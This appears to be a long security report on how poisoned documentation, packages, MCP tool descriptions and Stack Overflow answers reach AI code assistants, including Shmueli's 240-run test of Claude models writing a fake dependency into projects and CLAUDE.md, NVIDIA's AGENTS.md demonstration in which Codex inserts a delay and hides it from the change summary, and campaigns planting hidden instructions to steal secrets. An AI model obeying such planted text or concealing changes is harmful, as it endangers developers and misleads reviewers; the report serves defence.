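Mickey Shmueli audited the project on 20–23 March 2026 and saw reasons to doubt its review. In *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Shmueli (2026) reports that documentation was often merged within hours and that some core team members merged their own changes almost at once. Three proposed security improvements, including one that would have verified the integrity of the content, had received no review. Contributors could also mark a document's source as "official" themselves. Where core members merge their own work, anyone who steals one of their accounts can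 merge changes without another person's approval.

In principle, Context Hub still had stricter controls on adding documents than Context7 had on adding rules. A person had to accept each Context Hub document, while Context7 passed on whatever an entry's owner had written.

### The 240-run test

To find out what an agent would do with a poisoned document that had got through, Shmueli wrote two integration guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, a widely used payment page. Each guide included a nonexistent package in its installation commands and code examples, and told the agent to make the package a requirement in the project's CLAUDE.md.

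He gave the guides to Claude Code, running it with three Anthropic models: Haiku (the smallest), Sonnet, and Opus (the most capable). Each model worked at four levels of effort, which control how much it reasons before it acts. He ran every combination of guide, model and effort level ten times, for a total of 240 runs. A script reset the project before each run and afterwards searched the files for the exact name of the package.

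Because the package name is invented, a model is very unlikely to produce it by itself, so a match in the files almost certainly came from Shmueli's guide. This makes the result easier to interpret than those of the experiments on vulnerable code.

| Model | Fake dependency written into the project's code | CLAUDE.md altered | Reply warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
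| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Haiku wrote the fake dependency every time, and its replies contained no warning, so a developer who read only the reply would have had no reason to open the files.

Sonnet's warnings were less useful than their number suggests. In some runs it flagged the package as suspicious but still added it to the project, so a developer who saw a warning could not assume that the package had been left out.

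Sonnet wrote the fake dependency less often with more reasoning effort, in 11 of 40 runs at the two higher levels compared with 24 of 40 at the two lower ones. Opus warned more often at the higher levels, in 27 of 40 runs compared with 12 of 40, but there is no sign that longer reasoning protected CLAUDE.md. With the Stripe guide, Opus altered the file in 10 of 20 runs at the higher levels and 5 of 20 at the lower ones, though the groups are small and the increase may be due to chance.

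All 15 of Opus's alterations came from the Stripe guide. Opus also warned about that guide less often, in 9 of 40 runs compared with 30 for Plaid. Shmueli suggests that so many packages surround Stripe that one more seems plausible, while a less familiar service makes the model more cautious. He adds that the guides differed in structure, so the comparison isn't controlled. The Stripe request also told the agent to follow the documentation, while the Plaid request asked it only to fetch the documentation and set up the project. That difference might account for some of the gap.

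Even if Context Hub's maintainers deleted the poisoned guide, the instruction would remain in the CLAUDE.md file of every project where an agent had already copied it, and it could pass to colleagues who clone the project. Shmueli describes this spread as proven, but his runs ended once the file had changed, and he did not test whether a second developer's assistant would follow the instruction.

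He did not publish the package either, so no hostile code ran. In a real attack, the attacker would register the package under the name in the guide, and its code could run with the developer's permissions as soon as the developer installed the project's dependencies. Shmueli points out that this code could also add the attacker's documents to Context Hub's list of sources on that machine, and clearing the tool's stored documents would not remove them. After an infection, the list of sources is therefore worth checking as well as the project.

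### How far the results carry

The test covered only part of an attack. Shmueli served the guides from his own disk and never sent them to the registry, which avoided exposing the public to a poisoned document but left the maintainers' review untested. The request named the document to fetch, so $r$ was 1 by design and the test measured only $g$.

The standing instructions probably raised $g$. They told the agent always to consult Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps in the documentation. The first instruction is close to normal use, since the project's introduction suggests telling an agent to use the tool and to remember it. The second goes further, although the official skill, a file of instructions that teaches an agent to use Context Hub, has a similar one. According to *context-hub* (2026), an automated audit by the software security company Socket, the skill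 tells the agent to treat fetched content as authoritative.

The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to what happened in March 2026 when a developer set an agent up to trust Context Hub, but a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it consults Context Hub as one source among several. Shmueli ran no comparison without the instruction to follow the documentation, so it is unclear how much of Haiku's perfect score was ordinary obedience to the user. He also identifies the models only by family, and later versions of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus may behave differently.

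Shmueli develops LAP, a rival to Context Hub that builds its documentation from official API specifications and accepts no community contributions. He discloses this, but his product benefits if community documentation fails badly in the test. The counts leave little room for bias, because a script produced them by exact matching and he has made the records of the runs available. The choice of instructions and his claim that Haiku is "100% exploitable" were matters of judgement, and the claim holds for his set-up but may not hold elsewhere.

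The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all three received the same guides and instructions. ImportSnare showed a similar spread between models. Using a more capable model gives a good deal of protection to a team whose assistant reads a community registry, but even Opus let some of the planted text into the file that guides later work.

### Context Hub since March 2026

It is unclear whether Context Hub now checks contributed documents. DepScope (2026), a service that tracks software packages, lists an update to the project's package on 27 April 2026, after the audit, but the release date does not show that the maintainers added a filter.

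Two automated audits on 6 May suggest that the official skill still had an important weakness, although their verdicts differed. Socket marked the skill as suspicious, mainly because it extends the agent's trust to outside content and so makes indirect prompt injection possible. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *context-hub* (2026) passed the skill as safe but recorded the same weakness, that the agent fetches documentation it has been told to treat as an authority.

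The records also conflict on a smaller point, whether the project had a security policy. Shmueli wrote that it had no policy and no documented way to report a vulnerability. But the entry that Ecosyste.ms made on 20 March, the day his audit began, lists a security policy file among the project's documents. He may have checked before the maintainers added it. The file does not resolve the separate complaint about unreviewed security proposals.

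Agents may also become authors on Context Hub. They can already attach notes to a document. Shmueli describes these as notes for other agents, but the project's introduction says they stay on the developer's machine and appear only when that developer's agent fetches the document again. In his launch letter, Ng said he planned to let agents share what they discover about tools and documentation errors, but that this was not yet implemented. If notes were shared, an agent misled by a poisoned page could recommend its contents to other agents, and maintainers would have to review text written by agents as well as by people.

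Shmueli proposes that Context Hub scan documents for instructions and unknown packages when it builds the registry, and that it replace the self-declared "official" label with cryptographic proof that the contributor controls the product's domain. The scan would have caught his own guides, because their package did not exist, but it might miss an attacker's guide if the attacker had registered the package first. Proof of domain control would stop a stranger from posing as Stripe, but it would not stop someone who controls a product's domain because they bought it after it lapsed.

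### A publisher's own server

A publisher can also serve its documentation to assistants directly, without a collector. Microsoft has done this since June 2025 for Microsoft Learn, its documentation site. Its Learn MCP Server gives an assistant tools to search the documentation, fetch a whole page and find code samples (Microsoft, 2026). The results come from an index that Microsoft builds from Learn's content. Outsiders cannot register a library there or attach rules to one, so the path that Noma used on Context7 does not exist here.

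People can also change the pages themselves. Microsoft calls the content official, which identifies the publisher but not who wrote each sentence. Many Learn pages have had public GitHub repositories where readers can propose changes through pull requests, as they would for an open-source project, and Microsoft employees decide which to accept. Editing the pages directly requires access that Microsoft has granted or that someone has stolen.

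The server searches an index, so a bad edit could still appear in results for a while after Microsoft corrected the page. Microsoft says the server's content is as fresh as that of its own question-answering service, which uses the same index, but unlike Context7, Microsoft does not publish refresh times.

The operator of an MCP server also writes the description of each tool, which assistants read. Microsoft found that small changes in the wording of these descriptions could considerably alter how often agents used a tool. The operator can change the descriptions at any time, and connected assistants get the new version when they next refresh their session. Few developers look at these descriptions. Microsoft controls them on its Learn server, but on a small community server one volunteer with a single password may control them.

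A publisher's server covers only that publisher's products. Microsoft's server could help the developer of the Flask shop run the site on Microsoft's cloud, but for card payments the assistant would need a server from the payments company. Many smaller libraries have no server, so the assistant uses a collector or a web search instead. A publisher's server may also be run by another company. For example, the MCP addresses that Mintlify had to repair in November 2025 served its customers' documentation under the customers' own names.

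## Package registry pages and the files inside packages

A payments company that runs no server for assistants usually still publishes a library, which developers install from a package registry such as PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python or npm for JavaScript. Text from a registry can reach a code assistant through the public web page for each package or through the package's files on the developer's disk.

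### The page and the files

A package's author writes most of its registry page. The main text is usually the README, a file that explains what the package does and how to install and use it. npm's *zero one infinity readmes* explains that the download always includes the same file, so a sentence planted in it can reach a code assistant through both the page and the downloaded package.

The package also contains text that the page doesn't show. Python functions often have docstrings, short explanations written inside the code. Many JavaScript packages include type files, which list what each function accepts and returns, often with comments. An agent that is unsure how to call a payments function can open these files. It has good reason to prefer them to a web page, because they describe the exact version the project uses. The GitHub Copilot flaw that Maloyan and colleagues documented involved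 this kind of text.

A registry page can influence a developer who hasn't chosen a package yet. An assistant searching the web for a way to take payments in Flask may find the page and copy its installation command, but the page has to outrank other pages on the subject. Installed files have little competition as a source of information about how their own functions work, but they reach only developers who have the package. Some of those developers never chose it, because installing one package also installs the packages it depends on. Many search tools skip the folder of installed packages by default, so an agent will often read these files only when it looks for them specifically.

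### Changing the text

Briefly changing a page and then restoring it is harder on a package registry than on a documentation site. According to npm's *About package README files*, the README on a package's page changes only when the author publishes a new version, and npm does not let anyone alter a version after publication. For PyPI, *Immutability of Release Metadata in Warehouse* (Warehouse is the software behind PyPI) explains that even fixing a typo in a description requires a new release, because otherwise the page could stop matching the files. A PyPI maintainer later repeated on GitHub that a new release is the only supported way to change a project's details. An attacker who wants to plant text therefore has to publish a numbered release, which others can compare with the previous one.

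PyPI left a gap in this protection until July 2026. A release can consist of several files, such as one for each operating system, and a project could add files to a release years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen publishing token, a key that lets a program upload releases, could have added a malicious file to an old version that developers considered safe. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced that projects can no longer add files to a release more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attacker who had used the gap. The rule should inconvenience few projects, since only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release older than that.

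### Publishing a new package

To register a project on PyPI, a person needs an account with a verified email address and two-factor login, according to PyPI's *Common questions*. Both are free. PyPI refuses names that are too similar to an existing project's, names of modules that come with Python, and names its administrators have blocked. It also rejects descriptions that won't display properly, but this check covers only formatting, not what the description recommends. PyPI now automatically flags possible typosquats, packages whose names imitate a well-known one, when somebody creates them (PyPI, 2025).

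PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects a day, about twice the average for 2025, so PyPI could hardly read every description. It relies on outside researchers who scan packages and report malware. Most of that malware arrives in new packages. Some of these are typosquats, and others depend on their authors to promote them, for instance in forum answers.

Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports figures from ReversingLabs, a company that looks for malicious software. ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, about 90% of them on npm, while its count for PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891. These figures include only what the company detected, so they don't show how many malicious packages went unnoticed.

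In the PromptMink campaign, which ReversingLabs also discovered, attackers published bait packages that looked useful to cryptocurrency developers and to AI coding agents. The bait listed a second package as a dependency, which npm installed automatically. The harmful code was in the second package, so an assistant could have read the bait's page and files without finding any. VPN Central's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* reports that the malware entered a real project on 28 February 2026 through a change that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. The credit shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude or the developer picked the package, or whether the package's page influenced the choice.

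### Taking over an existing package

An attacker who takes over a popular package also gains its users and search ranking. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 such attacks between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI. The attacker held only a publishing token in six cases and the maintainer's whole account in the other six. On 31 March 2026, for example, an attacker used the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests, to publish two malicious versions.

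Maintainers can lose a token without being tricked. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of litellm, a library for calling language models, and telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service. Both projects ran the security scanner Trivy in their automated builds and referred to it by a label that its publisher could point at different code. When attackers compromised Trivy, the builds exposed the projects' PyPI tokens. The malicious releases collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. PyPI warns that attackers use tokens stolen in this way to take over more packages.

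One theft can spread to hundreds of packages. Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 attacked packages and 4,229 malicious versions in npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, and traced them to 33 incidents.

PyPI has made accounts harder to steal. It has required two-factor login for publishing since the beginning of 2024, and it reports that more than 52% of active users have a phishing-resistant form. It also checks periodically for expired email domains, because an attacker could buy the lapsed domain in a maintainer's email address and receive the maintainer's password reset.

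More than 50,000 projects now use trusted publishing, in which the project's build service uploads releases with a short-lived credential. This removes the need for a long-lived token but doesn't help when an attacker controls the build. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the packages' own trusted publishers.

The public record seldom shows that a package has been taken over. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert when a publisher new to the package appears. It missed all 21 malicious npm releases for which he could identify or infer the publisher, because each attacker had used an account that had published the package before. An assistant that checks who published a package will therefore usually find the name it expects. Another rule flags releases that lack the usual proof of having come from the project's build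 service, but it can work only if earlier releases had such proof, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages met that condition.

### Adopting an abandoned package

An attacker can also acquire a package by asking PyPI or the package's owner for it. PyPI has a procedure, PEP 541, for transferring an abandoned project's name. It handled more than 500 requests under PEP 541 in 2025 and cut the wait for a first review from a nine-month backlog to less than a week on average. *CHASE* (2026), which presents a system for detecting malicious Python packages, lists this procedure among the things that complicate the threat, along with packages that begin harmlessly and turn malicious in an update. An owner who is willing to help can add the attacker as an owner directly, without involving PyPI.

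Deleted projects are easier to exploit. When an owner deletes a project from PyPI, any other user can register its name. An attacker who does this can't upload the old files again, but old tutorials and forum answers will still contain the command to install the package, and an assistant that retrieves one of them may repeat the command.

npm never allows the same name and version number twice, and it blocks new versions for 24 hours after an owner withdraws a whole package. Notes on GitHub about npm's policies, probably from 2024 or earlier, report that another person can then obtain the name through a manual application, and that it is unclear how npm vets the applicants.

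### Packages that carry text for AI tools

One confirmed case is eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, an npm package that imitated a popular code-checking tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reports that Koi Security found a sentence in the package that had no function in the program. Investigators believe the attacker meant it to persuade AI security scanners that the code was safe. A code assistant does much the same job as these scanners when a developer asks it to check a package before installation.

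This kind of text takes effect only if a model opens the file. A package that runs code on the developer's machine can avoid this limit by writing its own text where an assistant is certain to look.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, demonstrated this with OpenAI's Codex. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a small Go program that printed a greeting and depended on a library the team had made malicious. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting. When the library ran during the build, it checked whether it was inside a Codex environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project only if it was.

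Codex treated the new file as the project's own guidance and followed its instruction to insert a five-minute delay into the program. It also inserted a comment that led the model summarising the change to omit the delay, so a reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed it. The demonstration was crude in that the altered program NVIDIA shows still prints the old greeting, so a developer who ran it would have seen that Codex had not done the job.

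The attack's main limitation, which NVIDIA acknowledges, is that the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment. Such an attacker could steal whatever the environment holds or edit the program directly, without involving the assistant. OpenAI received the report on 1 July 2025 and concluded on 19 August that the attack did not significantly increase the risk a compromised dependency already poses. It planned no changes, and NVIDIA calls OpenAI's assessment fair.

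Malicious code can only make edits written in advance. With an AGENTS.md file, the attacker can have the agent fit a change to whatever program it finds and describe the work in a way that reviewers accept. The demonstration also had internet access turned off for the agent. A malicious library can't easily send anything out of such an environment, but the agent's changes leave it in a pull request to the company's code. NVIDIA reports a single scenario and no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably Codex would follow such a file.

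Criminals have since used the same approach. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* describes a campaign that began on 19 May 2026 and involved 34 malicious packages, in 384 versions, on npm, PyPI and Crates.io (the Rust registry). The packages posed as tools for cryptocurrency and AI developers. The npm packages shared a program that wrote CLAUDE.md files and .cursorrules files, Cursor's equivalent, and hid instructions in them using invisible zero-width characters. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026), which reports findings by Socket, explains that the instructions were meant to make assistants search for secrets and send them out. OSV's public malware record *MAL-2026-4281* lists the shared program in one of the npm packages, project-init-tools. The planted files show that the attackers tried to use assistants to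 steal secrets, but not whether any assistant followed the instructions.

In another campaign, SANDWORM_MODE, malicious npm packages installed an MCP server on the victim's machine. According to SC Media, again reporting Socket's research, the server offered the assistant three tools that sounded like routine developer aids, but their descriptions instructed the assistant to collect passwords and keys. A developer could get this server just by installing a package, even if they had carefully chosen all their other MCP servers.

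In all three examples, the package ran code before the assistant read the text. A developer can block some of that code, for instance by disabling npm install scripts, but installation still puts the README, docstrings and type files on the disk.

### Withdrawal and quarantine

Registries limit an owner's power to withdraw a package, because other software may depend on it. On npm, owners can withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have a single owner. The maintainer of a popular package like axios can't meet these conditions and so, after a takeover, has to ask npm to remove the malicious version.

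PyPI's administrators once had little choice but to delete a reported project permanently, so they were slow to act on uncertain reports. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) introduced a reversible alternative at a time when the index had one full-time security employee.

| Measure | Who applies it | Can people still install it? |
|---|---|---|
| npm deprecation | The owner | Yes, with a warning |
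| npm unpublishing | The owner, within the limits above | No |
| PyPI archiving | The project | Yes, but it can make no new releases |
| PyPI yanking | The project, one release at a time | Normally only by asking for that exact version |
| PyPI quarantine | Administrators, or an automatic system after trusted reports | No, and the owner can't change the project |
| PyPI deletion | The owner or administrators | No, and nobody can undo it |

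PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and released only one, after its owner had fixed a breach of the rules. Quarantine covers the whole project, so quarantining a popular package after a takeover also makes its safe versions unavailable. PyPI accepted this because it expected such cases to be rare. It designed quarantine to stop installation and editing but did not require it to hide the text on the project's page, so an assistant might still be able to read that page.

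### How long malicious packages stay up

Takeovers of well-known packages tend to end within hours. In the 12 takeovers that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days. He worked from public write-ups, which over-represent prominent attacks, so takeovers of obscure packages may last longer. Because malicious releases are often removed quickly, some developers wait a few days before installing any new release.

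A malicious release can spread widely within a few hours. PyPI quarantined litellm 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first malicious upload, and by then people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of litellm installations took whatever version was newest. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's lower count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Most of the gap comes from different figures for how long the versions were available, since both counts imply roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute.

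telnyx stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though the automatic system handled it without waiting for an administrator. Nearly two hours of that fell between the first report and the quarantine.

New malicious packages that few people use can stay on a registry for years. *CHASE* cites one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. The package had 37,100 downloads in that time, fewer than litellm's malicious versions received in an average hour. According to Briefly's *Malicious npm Package Uses Hidden Prompt and Script*, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 was uploaded in February 2024 and then downloaded thousands of times.

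*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI over three months. They fall between these extremes, with 39,420 downloads in total, or an average of about 180 each. As with Context7, download counts overstate the number of people affected, here partly because mirrors and security scanners also download packages.

PyPI's own response times look better because PyPI counts from the report, not the upload. In 2025 it handled 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. By that measure, the Amazon credential stealer could have been online for more than three years and still have counted as a quick removal.

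All these times are for packages with harmful code. A README that recommends an unsafe payment setting contains no malware for a scanner to detect, so it could plausibly stay up much longer.

### What removal leaves behind

A registry can stop new downloads from its own servers but can't delete files already on a developer's disk. Even on the registry, removal may be partial at first. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, recorded that evening in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious versions had been yanked and the quarantine lifted. Yanking alone would still have let projects install those versions if they requested them exactly. PyPI's later account also mentions removing releases.

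Companies and individuals run mirrors, which are servers that keep their own copies of the public registries, often for speed or as a backup. npm wrote in an old post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, that several thousand mirrors received each new public package within two to three seconds. A mirror doesn't necessarily delete a package when the registry does. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages, in 7,200 versions, on the major mirrors of PyPI.

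The most detailed measurement comes from Go, which has no registry that authors upload to. Developers' tools fetch each package, which Go calls a module, from its author's repository, usually through a public proxy run by Google. The proxy keeps a copy so that programs still build if the repository disappears. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) studied a campaign in which attackers copied legitimate modules, added code that downloaded and ran malware, and republished them under other account names. They searched more than 12 million entries in Go's index and confirmed 2,289 malicious versions.

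At least 99.4% of the malicious modules no longer available on GitHub could still be fetched from the proxy. Google's Go team acted on 1,377 versions after Bae and Yagemann reported them. They searched only for one campaign's pattern, so other malicious modules may remain. An assistant is unlikely to find an old copy on the proxy by itself because it would need the module's exact name, but a project that already lists the module will keep downloading it.

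Uninstalling a TrapDoor package would not necessarily remove the CLAUDE.md file it wrote, just as deleting a poisoned Context Hub guide would not undo the changes an agent had made. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the AGENTS.md file had not yet been committed, so it would have disappeared with the temporary environment, but the library could have written it again at the next build. A developer who finds a malicious package therefore has to remove it and then check every instruction file and MCP setting it could have changed.

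## Developer question-and-answer sites

Someone who publishes a malicious package still has to get developers to install it, and one way is to recommend it in answers to programming questions. The best-known site for programming questions is Stack Overflow, part of the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites. It has roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted.

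### Who may answer, edit, vote and delete

Stack Overflow lets almost anyone write, but only experienced users can remove what others have written. It measures experience by reputation, points that users earn mostly from votes on their posts. Most of the reputation thresholds below come from an undated community FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network's rules.

| Action on Stack Overflow | Reputation needed |
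|---|---|
| Suggest an edit to someone else's post | None |
| Answer a question | None, or 10 if the question is protected |
| Include more than two links | 10 |
| Vote up, or flag a post | 15 |
| Comment on any post | 50 |
| Vote down | 125 |
| Review first answers and late answers | 500 |
| Edit any post without approval | 2,000 |
| Vote to delete answers with a negative score | 20,000 |

Even people without a registered account can suggest an edit, but users with at least 2,000 points must approve it, according to Physics Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion forum of the network's physics site. This check matters because an edit to an established answer would inherit its votes and its place in search results, much as a hijacked package keeps its users. An attacker can't easily earn the right to skip the check. Each approved edit brings two points, but edits can earn at most 1,000 points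 in total, so the rest must come mostly from votes for the attacker's own posts.

In November 2025, Stack Overflow (2025) described "free votes" for users below the voting thresholds of 15 and 125 points. More people can now help judge an answer, but if these votes affect its score, an attacker with several new accounts might be able to change that score.

### From a first answer to its removal

Suppose someone opens an account and answers an old question about card payments in Flask with code that accepts a forged confirmation. The answer appears immediately. Stack Overflow added an anti-spam tool in 2025 that catches much of the repetitive spam, but it may miss a single answer written for one question because such an answer contains little repetition.

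The answer also enters a queue for review by other users. First answers and late answers have separate queues. The help pages of Stack Internal, the company version of the site, define a late answer as one posted at least 30 days after the question by someone with fewer than 10 points. Under Stack Overflow's guidance for the first-answer queue, reviewers should check that the author attempts a focused answer and doesn't repeat an existing one. One review is enough to dismiss the answer from the queue, so a hurried reviewer could let the payment code through.

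A reviewer who did notice the flaw would have limited options. According to Stack Overflow's help text, users should downvote an incorrect answer or explain the problem in a comment, not flag it. Reviewers of low-quality posts should choose "Looks OK" for an answer that addresses the question, even if it may be wrong. These rules make sense for a site where readers compare several answers and judge for themselves, but they also mean that the payment code could stay up with a negative score until enough users with 20,000 points vote to delete it.

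The author has little to lose. According to Stack Overflow's help pages, an author loses two reputation points for each downvote on an answer and 100 for six spam or offensive flags on one post, but reputation can never fall below one, which is where a new account starts.

Spam flags apply to an answer that advertises an unrelated package, so it should disappear sooner than an answer with plausible but insecure code. None of these rules sets a deadline for removing either kind of answer. A reader's warning in a comment helps a developer who uses a code assistant only if the assistant retrieves the comment along with the answer.

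### Two campaigns from 2024

In late May 2024, the security company Sonatype found a new package on PyPI called pytoileur. It was described as a tool for managing APIs, but it installed spyware on Windows computers and tried to collect browser data and access cryptocurrency accounts. Sonatype's *PyPI crypto-stealer targets Windows users, revives malware campaign* (2024) reports that a Stack Overflow account about two days old had recommended the package in three answers to unrelated debugging questions.

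The package had 264 downloads by the time Sonatype alerted PyPI, a day after its publication. IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* presents the downloads as following the answers, but Sonatype doesn't connect them. Some of the downloads may have come from mirrors and security scanners, so it is unclear whether anyone followed the advice.

A more careful campaign began the next month. Gelb and Zornstain, researchers at the security company Checkmarx, describe it in *StackExchange Abused to Spread Malicious Python Package That Drains Victims’ Crypto Wallets*. On 25 June the attacker uploaded a harmless package to PyPI to establish some credibility, and on 3 July released malicious versions of it. A second package listed the first as a dependency and was named after Raydium, a cryptocurrency trading platform. Raydium had no official Python library,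 so anyone looking for one would have found the attacker's package.

The attacker then looked on Stack Exchange for popular questions about Raydium and Solana, the blockchain that Raydium runs on. Under one with thousands of views, they posted a detailed answer that referred to the package. Vumetric's *Hackers Distributing Malicious Python Packages via Popular Developer Q&A Platform* (2024) mentions multiple answers and reports 2,082 total downloads of the campaign's packages. Gelb and Zornstain describe only one answer. They found screenshots that the malware had taken on victims' computers, identified one victim and learned that the thief had emptied that person's cryptocurrency wallet. They don't say how many victims had read the answer.

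Both campaigns targeted people. The pytoileur answers probably wouldn't have worked well on a code assistant, because a retriever looks for text that matches the question, and these answers didn't match the questions they were posted under. The Raydium answer was relevant, detailed and attached to a popular question, and much the same qualities help a passage rank. No official library competed with it either. An assistant asked to connect a Python program to Raydium could plausibly have retrieved the answer and installed the package.

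Later attackers have written text specifically for AI tools, as in the TrapDoor campaign of May 2026, but they put it in packages and instruction files. One press report from 2024 describes how a user lost the contents of a Solana wallet in an attack through an AI system. The study described below cites this case as evidence that AI applications pick up malicious material from the web, but doesn't trace the material to a question-and-answer site.

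Stack Overflow has also become more accepting of package recommendations since 2024. The site used to close questions that asked for opinions, but since 19 February 2026 all questions and answers may include recommendations based on experience (Stack Overflow, 2026). These are harder for a reviewer to check than code, because the reviewer can't tell whether the experience is real.

### A correct answer that leads to vulnerable code

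In the attacks described so far, the planted answer itself contains flawed code or a malicious package. In *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025) tested answers whose code was correct. They added a short string of characters, meaningless to a person, that made the model change the code when copying it. In one example, the answer's code reserved the right amount of memory for some image data and copied the right amount into it. The assistant's version copied one item too many, an error that can let an attacker take control of a program.

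The team took 35 recent Stack Overflow questions about Python, Java, C++ and PHP that the models could not answer without help. For each question, they started with a correct answer and chose a small change that would make its code unsafe. An automated search then adjusted the string until the model made that change. The search first used one fixed prompt. It then varied the question's wording, the assistant's instructions and the layout, because an attacker cannot know how a particular assistant builds its prompts.

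The search found a working string in 84% of cases, averaged over four models. This figure is weak evidence of how well the string would work in other prompts, because the search kept adjusting it until it worked on the prompts in use. The team therefore tested each working string on five new prompts. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Questions with a working string | Success rate of those strings on new prompts |
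|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27 of 35 | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 of 35 | 57% |
| Code Llama 7B | 33 of 35 | 64% |
| StarChat2 15B | 30 of 35 | 60% |

The last column averages 58%, but this excludes the questions for which the search had failed. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to about 49%. That is a better estimate of $g$, the probability that the model follows planted text, for an attacker who picks one of these questions and doesn't know the assistant's prompt.

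Zeng and colleagues also tried the strings on ChatChat, an open-source application set up as a coding assistant. They report a success rate of 76%, again counting only strings that had already worked. With Mistral, 23 of 28 strings succeeded, and with Code Llama, 23 of 33 did, or about two-thirds of the 35 questions for each model. ChatChat normally fetched answers through Stack Overflow's programming interface, but to avoid spreading harmful material, the team put the crafted answers on local pages and had the application search those. The test therefore did not measure whether Stack Overflow's users would have accepted the answers or how well the answers would have ranked.

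The paper argues that readers would vote for the answers because the code works. They might, but anyone who read the code closely would see the string. It averaged 33 tokens, which the paper calls unnoticeable because it is only about 3% of the model's input. But a person reading the answer doesn't see that whole input, and a line of gibberish inside a short code example would look odd. An experienced user could delete the line without approval.

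An assistant could also remove the strings, since they were in code comments, which have no effect when the program runs. When the team hid them in variable names instead, the success rate on Mistral fell from 80% to 11%. Stripping comments from retrieved code would therefore block most of this attack, but it would also remove legitimate explanations. It would do little against the flawed functions that Gadey and colleagues planted, which Code Llama copied almost as often without their comments.

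Creating the strings requires a copy of the model, because the search uses the model's internal calculations. The paper assumes that companies run open models on their own machines to keep their code private. Even then, the attacker may not have the same version. About half of the working strings still succeeded on models compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

Zeng and colleagues tested no commercial models and none larger than 15 billion parameters, leaving both for future work. Their four models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results don't show whether a leading assistant of October 2026 would be misled in the same way. To use the method against a model like Claude or GPT, an attacker would also have to build the string on another model and hope that it worked on the target too.

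### The decline in new questions

Developers posted 207,204 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, or about 47 a day. PPC Land took both monthly totals from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's posts. Part of the decline came before generative AI, and Poleg cautions in *Questions Humans Still Ask* against blaming AI alone for the rest.

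Published counts for the same month don't always agree. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions for December 2025, down 78% in a year. In August 2026, the Data Explorer showed 3,314 for December 2025, down 81.5% from the 17,938 it showed for December 2024. The counts probably differ because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so its count for a month shrinks as moderators and authors delete posts.

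The figures support this explanation. A fall of 78% to 3,862 implies roughly 17,500 questions in December 2024, close to the later count for that month. The two sources nearly agree on the older month and differ by 14% on the newer one, as one would expect if most deletions happen in a question's first months. Counts for old months change little, and Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses data up to 2022, has 209,224 questions for March 2014, only 1% more than the Data Explorer showed in August 2026. The count of 1,442 for July 2026 will probably shrink too.

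Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 300 questions a month. The article appeared on 5 January 2026, when the data for January covered only a few days. January eventually reached 2,910 questions, or 94 a day, so 300 is about three days' worth.

### How many developers an answer can reach

Code assistants can still retrieve old answers even when fewer new questions are posted. In November 2025 Stack Overflow opened an official MCP server that lets assistants search the site and retrieve answers. Stack Overflow (2025) described it as a beta limited to 100 requests a day. The limit applies to each user, and users must log in, according to the server documentation reproduced in the directory entry *Stack Overflow*.

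The limit restricts heavy use but does little to protect an individual developer, since a single request can retrieve a planted answer. Assistants can also reach the same archive in other ways. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists an unofficial server that allows 300 requests a day without a key and 10,000 with one. An assistant with web search may not need either server.

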